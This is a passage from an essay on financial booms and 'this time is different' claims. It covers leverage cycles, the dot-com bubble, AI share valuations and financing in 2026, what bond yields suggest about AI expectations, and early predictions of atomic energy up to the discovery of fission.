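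This arithmetic comes from Adrian and Shin's *Liquidity and Leverage* (2008), which uses a rise of 1 percent instead of 10. *Liquidity and Leverage* also compares changes in assets with changes in leverage, using American data from 1963 to 2006, to see who behaves this way. When households' assets rose in value, their leverage fell, because they mostly did not borrow enough to restore it. Commercial banks kept leverage roughly constant, like the investor in the table. Securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, increased their leverage as their assets grew. If the investor had raised his leverage from 10 to 12 after the rise, he would have held 240 of assets on 220 of debt. The same 5 percent fall, followed by a return to a leverage of 10, would then have made him sell 148 of assets instead of 90.

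Adrian and Shin trace this to how the firms manage risk. A dealer uses models to estimate how much it could lose, and adjusts its holdings to keep that estimate within bounds. When markets are calm, the estimate falls, so the dealer borrows more. Its leverage therefore depends on a belief about the future drawn from the recent past, much like the belief in the Great Moderation.

Lehman Brothers had equity of about 4 percent of its assets in November 2005, so a 4 percent loss on those assets would have wiped it out. Adrian and Shin studied five investment banks, including Lehman. By the time the paper was revised in January 2009, three of the five had gone bankrupt or sold themselves in distress, and the other two had become bank holding companies.

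When asset prices rise, securities dealers' balance sheets strengthen, and the dealers borrow to buy more assets, which can push prices up further. Whether this loop moves whole markets is harder to establish. "Liquidity and Leverage" (Adrian and Shin, 2010) reports that changes in dealers' short-term borrowing helped to forecast changes in the stock market volatility that investors expected. This fits the loop, though some common cause could move both. The loop explains the housing boom only through lenders, since households were passive. As rising prices strengthened lenders' balance sheets, they had room for more loans and searched harder for borrowers. Once the reliable borrowers had mortgages, lenders would naturally turn to unreliable ones.

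### Why booms turn

Soros describes the same loop in words in his account of the property boom, and he divides a typical boom into stages. At first few people notice that earnings are improving. Then they recognise the trend, and their expectations reinforce it. A setback may test the trend, and if it survives, people become so confident that later bad news no longer shakes them. The gap between expectations and earnings widens until many participants see it. In the "twilight period" that follows, they keep taking part although they no longer believe in the boom. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Finally the trend turns, and borrowers have to sell.

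Government debt can go through the same cycle without any collateral. In the 1970s banks judged countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to output, which they took to be objective even though lending improved them. If loans help a country's output grow from 100 to 150 while its debt grows from 30 to 40, the ratio falls from 30 percent to 27, and the country looks like a better borrower. If the lending then stops and output slips to 120, the ratio rises to 33 percent with no new loans. In 1980 the American central bank raised interest rates to fight inflation, and Soros dates the bursting of this bubble to 1982.

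In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the economist Hyman Minsky offered a reason why long calm should produce such booms. He sorted borrowers by how much of their debt payments their income covers. A firm might owe 100 at 5 percent interest and have to repay 10 this year. If it earns 20, it can pay both the interest and the repayment, which Minsky calls hedge finance. If it earns 8, it can pay the interest of 5 but has to replace most of the maturing debt with new debt, which he calls speculative finance. If it earns 3, it must borrow or sell something just to pay the interest. He calls this Ponzi finance, after a swindler who paid early investors with later investors' money, although a Ponzi borrower in his sense need not be dishonest.

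Minsky holds that an economy of mostly hedge borrowers is stable, but that over a long period of prosperity it shifts towards speculative and Ponzi borrowers. If the central bank then raises interest rates from 5 to 9 percent, the firm that earns 8 percent can no longer cover its interest, so its speculative finance becomes Ponzi finance. Firms sell assets to raise cash, and asset prices collapse. The boom can therefore end without an outside shock. Minsky presents these claims as theorems but does not prove them in the paper.

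In his theory, belief affects profits as well as prices. One firm's spending on machines is another firm's income, and in the simplest version of his model total profits equal total investment. So when businessmen and bankers expect investment to continue, they invest, which creates profits that firms can use to pay their debts. Their optimism is therefore self-fulfilling for a time.

Rogoff and Reinhart's explanation depends on forgetting, while Minsky's does not, and this matters for the remedy. Rogoff and Reinhart proposed an international regulator with a long memory, which would collect data on debts and be less exposed to lobbyists than national regulators are. Kliesen doubts that it would achieve much. He cites a study of the financial risk reports that the central banks of Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain published before and during the crisis. The reports had generally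 identified the right risks but not how severe they would be, and it is unclear whether they reduced the damage. Prince's remark also suggests that recognizing a risk may not be enough, because a banker who expects a boom to end still loses business if he pulls out early.

The argument that finance is a special case depends on traders cancelling a claim by trading on it. In a credit boom, the people who act on the claim confirm it. People who expected house prices to rise borrowed and bought, which pushed prices up. Doubters could do little to stop them because nobody can borrow a house and sell it short, so most could only stay out. Arbitrage therefore played little part in the claim's failure. The claim that severe crises were a thing of the past did defeat itself, but through debt, because people who believed it borrowed until it was false. The same can happen with any asset that people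 buy with borrowed money, whatever technology lies behind it.

### Forty-two countries, with and without crises

If booms cause crises in this way, crises should be partly predictable. Many officials thought otherwise, including Hank Paulson and Tim Geithner, who dealt with the American crisis as Treasury secretaries and said that such events cannot be reliably foreseen. Theories that treat crises as self-fulfilling runs imply the same.

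To test this, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, used data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, including every year for which they had figures, whether or not a crisis followed. A crisis began in 4 percent of these country-years. Fast credit growth alone was a weak warning sign. When private debt had grown one standard deviation faster than average relative to output over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was 5.3 percentage points higher, but this relationship accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation in crises within countries.

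Fast debt growth was a much stronger warning of a crisis when asset prices had risen too. The table shows the percentage of country-years followed by a crisis within three years, grouped by how fast business debt and share prices had grown over the previous three years.

| Growth of business debt | Share prices in lowest third | Share prices in middle third | Share prices in top third |
|---|---|---|---|
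| Middle fifth | 4.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Top fifth | 19.3 | 19.4 | 45.3 |

High share prices alone were not especially dangerous, and fast borrowing alone was moderately so. Greenwood and colleagues call the combination of the two the red zone. A country enters it when business debt has grown by about 9 percent of output or more and share prices have risen by about 30 percent after inflation. They define a similar zone for household debt and house prices. Countries in the household zone had a 37 percent chance of a crisis within three years, and the United States was in it from 2002 to 2006.

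The household figures fit the theory less well. When household debt had grown fast and house prices had done badly, the chance of a crisis was 28 percent, compared with 13 percent when house price growth was middling. Perhaps the boom had already ended in some of those countries.

The 45 percent figure comes from about 75 country-years, 34 of which were followed by a crisis within three years. Neighbouring years in one country are not independent, so the figure rests on fewer separate cases than that. Sweden, for example, was in the business zone from 1987 to 1989 and again in 1998, and had crises that began in 1991 and 2008. Under the three-year rule, 1988 and 1989 count as two correct warnings of the 1991 crisis, while 1987 counts as a false alarm because the crisis began four years later. The researchers adjust their standard errors for such overlaps, and the difference from middling years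 remains highly significant.

The results are similar when each threshold uses only data available up to that year instead of data from the whole period, so the signal might have been usable at the time. The results also hold when the analysis stops before 2008. Historians' lists of crises differ, but the findings are much the same with Reinhart and Rogoff's list, which includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that the list used here leaves out.

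Crises are therefore only partly predictable. More than half of the warnings from the business zone were not followed by a crisis within three years, and 36 percent of crises came without a warning from either zone. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007 but had a crisis in 2008. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in the zone worldwide, their estimated probability of a crisis in Germany rose to 37 percent. A boom seems to make a financial system vulnerable, but the timing of the panic still depends on when lenders lose confidence.

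They advise governments to act on such warnings, for instance by making banks hold more equity. If governments do, fewer booms will end in crisis, and the red zone will look like a worse predictor than it was. We cannot tell from their sample whether this has happened, because their last forecasts date from 2012.

### Claims that came true

Rogoff and Reinhart show that people often said "this time is different" before a crisis, but this doesn't show that people who say it are usually wrong. Suppose that experts made the claim in 100 booms, and 40 of them ended in crisis. Someone who studied only the crises would find the claim before all 40 and might conclude that it always fails, because they would miss the 60 booms that ended quietly. Greenwood and colleagues avoid this mistake by including the quiet years, but they recorded debts and prices, not what people claimed. Neither work therefore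 shows how often the claim is wrong.

The book's data also fit the housing crisis imperfectly. Kliesen notes, and the two economists admit, that the book concentrates on government debt, whereas the trouble in 2007 began with private mortgages. The evidence for the borrowing loop comes mainly from other work.

Reinhart and Rogoff found that countries can graduate from repeated government default, so the claim that "this time is different" is sometimes right. Someone who predicted in the early nineteenth century that France would stop defaulting every thirty years would have sounded like the many people who made such claims wrongly, but would have been correct. France, Germany and Britain defaulted in the twentieth century only in extreme circumstances, such as the aftermath of war, and by Reinhart and Rogoff's count the United States and Canada have avoided default altogether. Graduation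 is not always complete, though. Greece restructured its debts in 2012 while it was in the euro.

No country has outgrown banking crises. Rogoff said this surprised him and Reinhart, because they had expected rich countries to outgrow both defaults and banking crises. Minsky's theory may explain why they haven't. A government that repays for a century earns lenders' trust and builds a tax system that justifies it. Banks that go a long time without a crisis also earn trust, but they and their customers use it to borrow more, which makes the next crisis possible.

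## Internet shares from 1995 to 2002 and AI shares since 2023

During the housing boom, people's belief in stability encouraged the borrowing that destroyed it. Buyers of internet shares in the late 1990s believed in a network of computers, which kept working when the shares collapsed. Buyers of AI shares today are in a similar position. People use the products, but nobody yet knows whether the companies will earn enough to justify their share prices.

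### Four claims about the internet

The first website appeared in 1991, and the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public in August 1995. Over the next few years, enthusiasts made four claims that people often treated as one: nearly everyone would use the internet, it would make the whole economy more productive, internet companies would earn high profits for a long time, and their shares would keep rising.

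Internet use spread as fast as the enthusiasts hoped. According to *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009), the number of web servers grew from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001. By mid-2005 it had reached 65 million, although internet shares had crashed.

Productivity also grew faster. Pástor and Veronesi quote a 2006 speech in which Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that output per hour had grown by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and by about 2.5 percent from 1995 to 2000. That increase shortens the time output per hour takes to double from 47 years to 28. After the crash, growth sped up again to 3.5 percent a year until the end of 2003, then eased to about 2.25 percent, so the faster growth outlasted the share boom by several years. The internet may explain only part of it, because other things,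 including cheaper computers, also affect productivity.

The claim about profits was much harder for the companies to meet. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) cites an estimate by the economists Ofek and Richardson of what buyers at the peak were assuming. Average earnings across several hundred internet companies had to grow faster than those of some of the fastest-growing single companies of the past, and investors had to accept no return for decades. In an earlier version of the estimate, from slides by Brunnermeier and Nagel, earnings had to grow by about 3,000 percent in ten years, to 31 times their starting level, or 41 percent a year. A few of the companies, such as Amazon, eventually became hugely profitable, but buyers were assuming that the average company would, and many were still losing money.

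The claim about share prices failed within a few years. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Most of the rise and fall took place in the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest price-to-sales ratios. An investor who correctly predicted in 1996 that the internet would change the economy would have made nothing by holding the index until October 2002.

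### What defeated the claim about prices

Share prices already reflected much of the internet's expected success. A buyer at the peak who wanted a return of 10 percent a year, instead of the zero in Ofek and Richardson's estimate, needed earnings to grow about eightyfold in ten years. His return could therefore be disappointing even if the internet did nearly everything its admirers expected. But that alone can't explain a loss of about three-quarters, so he probably overpaid as well.

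Competition is another reason why a useful technology can be a poor investment. Suppose an ordinary shop spends $10 to sell and deliver a book, and an online shop spends $6. If there is only one online shop, it can charge nearly as much as ordinary shops and keep most of the $4 difference. If there are twenty, they undercut each other until the charge is a little over $6, and most of the $4 goes to readers. Productivity rises by the same amount in both cases. After 2000, productivity grew faster while share prices collapsed, which fits this account but does not prove it, since overpriced shares would have fallen anyway.

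The supply of shares grew too. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders and early backers usually keep most of them. Suppose enthusiasts will put $500 million into a company with 10 million shares on the market. The price can be $50. If the founders later sell another 40 million shares and the enthusiasts have no more money, their $500 million supports a price of only $10, unless buyers who were less keen at $50 step in. Companies also paid for acquisitions with new shares. In January 2000 the internet provider AOL announced it would buy the media company Time Warner for about $182 billion in stock.

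High prices encouraged both the competition and the new shares. Investors who saw how much the market paid for one online shop were willing to finance another, and founders had good reason to sell shares. Belief that prices would keep rising therefore made further rises less likely. But belief that internet use would grow helped make it true, because investors' money paid for websites that people could visit.

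### Why professional traders did not stop the boom

Traders who recognised that the shares were too expensive could have sold them short, which would have pushed the price down early. Hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and are free to borrow and sell short, were best placed to do this. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied what the funds did instead.

American rules require any institution that manages more than $100 million to report its larger shareholdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel used these reports to follow 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They chose the managers from lists that predated the period, to avoid favouring funds that did well later. They defined technology shares as the expensive fifth of Nasdaq described above, which included nearly all internet shares and companies such as Cisco.

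Technology shares made up a larger proportion of the hedge funds' portfolios than of the market as a whole. The funds' holdings peaked relative to the market's in September 1999, six months before prices did. The reports leave out short positions, so the funds might also have been betting against these shares, but their returns moved as if they were not. They tended to cut their holdings of a share before it collapsed and move to others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter, or roughly 19 percent a year. The funds had no such advantage in other kinds of shares, which suggests that they knew something about the boom in particular.

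Some people who knew that shares were overpriced still bought them, partly because betting against them was dangerous. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that real arbitrage, unlike the textbook kind, almost always needs capital and is usually risky, and that the professionals who do it use other people's money. Suppose that a fund has $100 million from its clients and sells short $50 million of shares that are worth half their price. If the price doubles before it falls, the fund loses $50 million. The bet is now better than before, because the shares are worth a quarter of their price, but the clients see only that half their money has gone. If they withdraw half of the rest, the fund must buy back most of the shares it sold short, which pushes the price up further. So traders may be least able to correct prices when prices are furthest from what the shares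 are worth.

This happened to Tiger Management, one of the best-known funds of the time. It had the least invested in technology of the few large funds that resisted the boom, and it did not survive until the crash. Soros's firm took a different position on technology, and its clients' money moved very differently.

Fear of losses explains why funds did not sell short, but not why they bought. Brunnermeier and Nagel explain the buying with a theory that Brunnermeier had developed with Dilip Abreu. No fund is large enough to end a boom alone. The biggest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while all Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion in 1999. A fund that sells too soon misses the gains, and one that sells too late takes the losses, so each holds on until it thinks the others are about to sell. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu, 2011)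 reports trading that fits this theory. Professional investors bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did, then sold heavily in March 2000 while individuals, especially the customers of discount brokers, stepped up their buying.

Other professionals probably just followed the trend. Greenwood and Nagel found in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* that younger mutual fund managers held more technology shares near the peak than older managers did. The younger managers bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, while the older managers did not.

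Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work a clinical study because it covers one boom and a few dozen managers, but it is enough to undermine the idea that popular claims always fail quickly in markets. For about two years, some of the cleverest investors acted on the claim about internet shares by buying them, which helped it come true for a while.

### A boom and bust without mistakes

Pástor and Veronesi think that a rise and fall of this kind can happen even if nobody overpays. In their mathematical model, a new technology changes productivity by an unknown amount, which could be positive or negative. Investors try it out on a small scale, watch the results, and then decide whether the whole economy should switch to it. Switching is irreversible and uses up some capital. It makes sense only if the expected gain in yearly productivity is at least

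−log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

where κ is the fraction of capital lost in switching, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is a little less than the number of years left to enjoy it. If A is 10, switching costs a tenth of capital, γ is 4 and σ is 2 percentage points, the gain must be at least 1.1 + 0.6, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. Uncertainty raises the threshold, so it is worth experimenting before switching.

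Shares boom and then bust because the risk changes while people are learning about the technology. While the technology is a small experiment, its failure would do little harm to an investor who holds many other shares. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on it, its failure would make everybody poorer at the same time, and investors can't avoid that risk by diversifying. They then demand a higher return for holding the shares, which they can get only by paying less now for the same future payment.

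Suppose investors expect a company's share to be worth $100 in ten years and require a return of 8 percent a year. They pay $46 for it. Good news about the technology raises the expected value to $150, and the price rises to $69. More good news then makes adoption across the economy nearly certain, and investors start to require 15 percent. The price falls to $37, although the expected value is still 50 percent higher than it was at the start.

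Nobody in the model can profit by predicting the fall, because nobody knows in advance which technologies the economy will adopt. Pástor and Veronesi ran 50,000 simulations, and on average investors earned what they had expected. The boom and bust appears only when one selects the simulations where the technology succeeded. Historians do much the same when they study railways and the internet and leave out technologies that never caught on.

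The data fit the model in several ways. The model implies that shares in the new technology should move more strongly with the rest of the market as adoption approaches. When other American shares rose or fell by 1 percent, Nasdaq shares moved by about 1 percent on average in 1997 and about 2 percent in mid-2002. The annual standard deviation of Nasdaq's price changes also rose, from 11 percent in 1995 to 47 percent at the start of 2002. Pástor and Veronesi then tested the model on American railways before the Civil War. Railway shares fell further than others up to and during 1857. By then the railways had recently begun to spread west of the Mississippi, and their success was not in much doubt.

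The model underestimates the size of the internet crash. In the version that Pástor and Veronesi adapted to the internet, the value of the new companies rises fivefold and then halves, whereas the Nasdaq rose fourfold and then lost three-quarters. The ratio of Nasdaq companies' market value to the capital on their books fell from 8.5 to 3.2 in 2.7 years, which is closer to the model. Pástor and Veronesi also date the adoption of the internet to 2002 partly because share prices stopped falling then, so the match in timing is less impressive than it looks. If nobody could foresee the falls, hedge funds should not have been able to sell individual shares just before they collapsed. They may have been lucky, but that seems unlikely because they had an advantage of 4.5 percent a quarter in technology shares and none elsewhere.

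Rising risk probably explains some of the fall in internet shares, and overpaying explains the rest. The internet's success did not protect its shareholders, and in Pástor and Veronesi's account it helped bring the shares down.

### AI shares and the money behind them

In December 2025 the Bank of England said that American share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble of 2000 (The Independent, *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot-com bubble, Bank warns*, 2025). By late November 2026 worries about AI companies had pushed the main share indices down by 4 to 6 percent in three months (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank still considered valuations stretched on some measures and heavily dependent on technology companies making the profits that investors expect from AI.

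AI companies are rapidly increasing their borrowing. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, a few technology companies that run enormous data centres. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Greek news report *AI*, from newmoney, says that if other AI companies are included, the industry now borrows more in a year than most governments, including Britain's. It also cites JPMorgan forecasts of $368 billion in AI-linked bonds in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027. Dina's *'Not everybody always wins'* (2026) gives a Bank of England figure of about $450 billion of AI debt already in 2026. The totals differ, presumably because they cover different companies and kinds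 of debt.

The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers could be liable for slightly more than $4 trillion. This includes existing debt, leases, promised purchases, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Some of it may never fall due, since a guarantee costs nothing unless somebody else fails to pay.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a company's customers pay it with its own money. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer of AI models, which spends it all on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, and its investors may take this as proof of demand. If the developer's own customers pay it only $2 billion, outside demand is a fifth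 of those reported sales. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) mentions similar worries about the chipmaker Nvidia, which has been backing the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. Some private funds that lend to data centres have become choosier about projects.

With circular financing, confidence in AI demand raises sales, and those sales justify the confidence, until somebody outside the circle has to pay. Borrowing adds the danger that falling prices will force borrowers to sell assets, as happened in 2008. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England had already found in July that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly.

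The IMF warned in October 2026 that the world economy was vulnerable to a fall in AI shares. Hale (2026), in *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy*, and Landymore (2026), in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*, both call it a bubble in their headlines. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was more careful in a speech described in LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. He said that AI companies might be overvalued, or that returns might take longer to arrive than investors expect. He also called himself an "optimist on AI" and thought it could raise economic growth. He was in effect separating the question of whether AI shares are overpriced from the question of whether AI will help the economy, as one can with hindsight for the internet.

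Other economists explain high spending and high share prices without a bubble. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) mention two such explanations in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. Wachter and Wachter argue that large American technology companies' spending on AI makes sense if they expect fast but highly uncertain economic growth. Chen suggests that people may buy shares as a hedge against AI progress. For example, someone who fears losing his job to AI might buy AI shares as insurance and accept a low return on them, just as he accepts a loss on fire insurance in a year without a fire.

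Neither argument shows whether prices are too high. The Bank attributes some of the recent price swings to uncertainty about how quickly companies can build data centres and how much they will earn from them, and nobody can yet check those earnings.

### The interest-rate test

A share price depends on competition, the number of shares and the mood of the market as well as on the technology. A government bond pays a fixed sum whoever wins the AI race. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, therefore proposes looking for investors' beliefs about AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation.

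People who expect to be much richer in the future have little reason to save. Suppose Anna spends $100 this year and expects to spend $102 next year. An extra dollar is worth less to her when she has more, and in the simplest case its value is inversely proportional to her spending. She also discounts next year by 1 percent because she is a little impatient. She will lend a dollar for a year only if she gets back at least 1.01 × 1.02, or about $1.03. If she expects to spend $110 next year, she wants 1.01 × 1.10, or about $1.11. So if everyone expects growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2, the real interest rate should be around 11 percent instead of 3.

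Chow and his colleagues add that the fear of extinction has the same effect as the hope of growth. Someone who thinks that humanity has a 3 percent chance of dying out each year will want about 3 percentage points more interest, because there is a 3 percent chance that nobody will be there to spend the repayment. Uncertainty works the other way, since people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save as a precaution. The standard formula that combines these effects is

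real rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + yearly risk of extinction − ½γ² × variance of growth

where γ again measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The table gives the results for an impatience of 1 percent.

| Expected growth | Extinction risk per year | Standard deviation of growth | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 3% | 5% |
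| 10% | 0 | 0 | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 3% | 0 | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 0 | 20 points | 9% | 13% |
| 2% | 0 | 20 points | 1% | −3% |

Investors who were confident of explosive growth could make a great deal of money if others did not share their view, by selling long-term bonds short and buying them back after interest rates rose. A bond that pays $100 after inflation in thirty years costs about $41 when the real interest rate is 3 percent and about $4 when it is 11 percent. If enough investors made this trade, bond prices would fall and interest rates would rise until the opportunity was gone. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) therefore takes low interest rates as evidence that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon, whether for good or ill.

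This test warrants caution, partly because the historical link between growth and real rates is not very firm. Chow and his colleagues find that medium-term real rates are higher in countries that expect and achieve faster growth, but earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. The bottom rows of the table also show how much depends on uncertainty, and beliefs about AI are extremely uncertain. An investor who is equally worried about mass unemployment and excited about growth may save more than before.

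The limits of arbitrage apply to bonds as well. An investor who expects rates to jump in 2035 could lose money for years beforehand, and his clients may withdraw their money before he is proved right. Someone who expects extinction can't collect on the bet. He can gain from being right only by borrowing money and spending it now, and lenders restrict how much anyone can borrow. The test also measures only what investors believe, and in 1999 their beliefs were a poor guide to the profits of internet companies.

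Interest rates also move for many other reasons. By November 2026 government bond yields in several rich countries had reached their highest levels for nearly twenty years, though they were still far below 11 percent. The Bank of England attributed the British rise mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which had led investors to expect higher rates from the central bank. It also thought that AI investment might be pushing up real rates worldwide by increasing demand for money to build data centres, which is a different mechanism from people expecting to be much richer soon.

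### How bonds react to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of these problems by looking at changes in bond yields instead of their levels. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. If investors take transformative AI seriously, yields should move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds on and around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

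Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates, as many in each year as there had been releases, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. For the fifteen trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds they tested, which means a result this extreme would occur about 4 percent of the time if the releases had no effect. Over thirty days on either side, the p-value was 0.13, which is not strong evidence.

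Some releases disappoint people, so the study also sorted them by how forecasts of when general AI will arrive changed on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that brought good news about progress, and the pattern remained after leaving out any one, two or three releases.

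This is the opposite of what the simple test predicts if releases made investors more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction. Taken literally with γ = 2, the results imply that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ.

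An earlier version of the paper covered only 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered its title question "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean towards yes. Something about the releases changed the price of an asset not directly related to AI, and they think this suggests that investors take the possibility of transformation seriously, whatever kind they have in mind.

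Yields could fall for several reasons even as investors become more optimistic about growth. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and put some of their gains into safe bonds. The people whose buying sets bond prices may expect to lose from AI even if the economy as a whole gains. Or investors may think that faster growth will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, favours a mixture of this last reason and precautionary saving. These possibilities weaken the interest-rate test, because if any of them is right, low rates no longer imply that investors expect slow growth.

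The choice of releases may also affect the results. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren's reply to the earlier version, found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi may therefore overestimate the overall effect of AI news, because all four companies in their main sample keep their leading models closed. However, they report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

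Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily, and one run of bad economic news that year could affect several of them. Yields also began to fall ten days or more before the releases, which may be because outside experts sometimes had early access or because of an unrelated trend. The result is interesting, but it is too fragile and has too many possible explanations to establish what investors believe about AI, let alone whether they are right.

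### What a crash would show about AI

The internet's history gives little support for the conclusion many people would draw if AI shares lost three-quarters of their value, that the technology had been overrated. A crash would show that the companies were worth less than buyers had paid, which could be because AI was less useful than they thought, because competition passed the benefits to users, or because lenders became nervous.

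Suppose someone gives even odds that AI will transform the economy within twenty years, and thinks a crash along the way is 60 percent likely if it does and 80 percent likely if it doesn't. After a crash, their probability of transformation should fall from 50 to 43 percent. If the twenty years pass without a crash, it should rise to 67 percent, but a few quiet years should change it much less, because booms can run for years before they end. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants a crash to count heavily against the technology has to explain why a crash would be unlikely if the technology worked. That is difficult because railway and internet shares both crashed even though the technologies worked.

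If AI shares crashed, the cause would matter more than the size of the fall. If customers stopped paying for AI services because they did not help, that would be direct evidence against the claim that the services are useful. A crash that followed a rise in interest rates, or the failure of one heavily indebted data-centre company, would be almost no evidence against it. Testing AI systems is a better way to measure what they can do.

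If a crash in AI shares led lenders to withdraw, however, companies would build fewer data centres, and AI could reach a given level later than forecast. The number of web servers kept growing after internet shares crashed in 2000, but much of what AI companies plan to build depends on loans they have not yet received.

Whether AI shares crash would be little evidence about the danger of AI killing large numbers of people. Investors value shares by what they expect to collect from them, so they have no reason to pay more or less because of what the shares would be worth in a possible future where they expect to be dead.

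## Nuclear energy: the bomb, cheap electricity and fusion

People who trade AI shares change the prices they are trying to predict, but opinions don't affect whether a uranium nucleus splits. Nuclear energy therefore shows how claims that "this time is different" turn out when trading can't make them false. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, scientists and officials correctly claimed that people could release the energy of the atomic nucleus in a bomb. They also claimed, wrongly, that nuclear power would make electricity almost free and that a British machine had reproduced the reaction that powers the sun.

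### Thirty years of failed predictions

People began to predict cheap atomic energy soon after Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected these predictions in *Nuclear Fission*. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and in 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy warned that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. When John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei at Cambridge in 1932, a newspaper looked forward to the end of tiresome manual labour. By then radium was used in medicine and on luminous watch dials, but it had not powered any vehicles or heated any homes.

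In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cambridge laboratory, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Cockcroft and Walton had fired protons at lithium, and each nucleus they split released about 17 million electron volts, a unit of energy for single particles. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If accelerating each proton took a million electron volts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released.

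Rutherford was right about the means available in 1933. But according to a 1939 biography, he added that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, and that was wrong. Newspapers also dropped his qualification about the means available. The New Zealand report *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in the Ashburton Guardian, said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. In a 1936 lecture he was more open, saying that neutrons, which can enter a nucleus without being repelled because they have no electric charge, might open new possibilities if someone found a cheap way to produce them.

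By then the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a way. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls reading about the moonshine speech and then stopping at a red light in London. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. The reaction would supply its own projectiles, which would remove Rutherford's difficulty.

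Szilard did not know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it could break up and release a neutron. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He could not interest other physicists. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Blackett's skepticism was reasonable, since the patent relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Beryllium turned out to be stable, and Szilard's hopes had rested on a published mass of helium that was wrong. He then tried indium, which also failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

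That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is only a little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They calculated that each split, which Frisch named fission, released about 200 million electron volts, while even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few. Frisch detected the fragments in January 1939, and Szilard cabled London to keep his patent.

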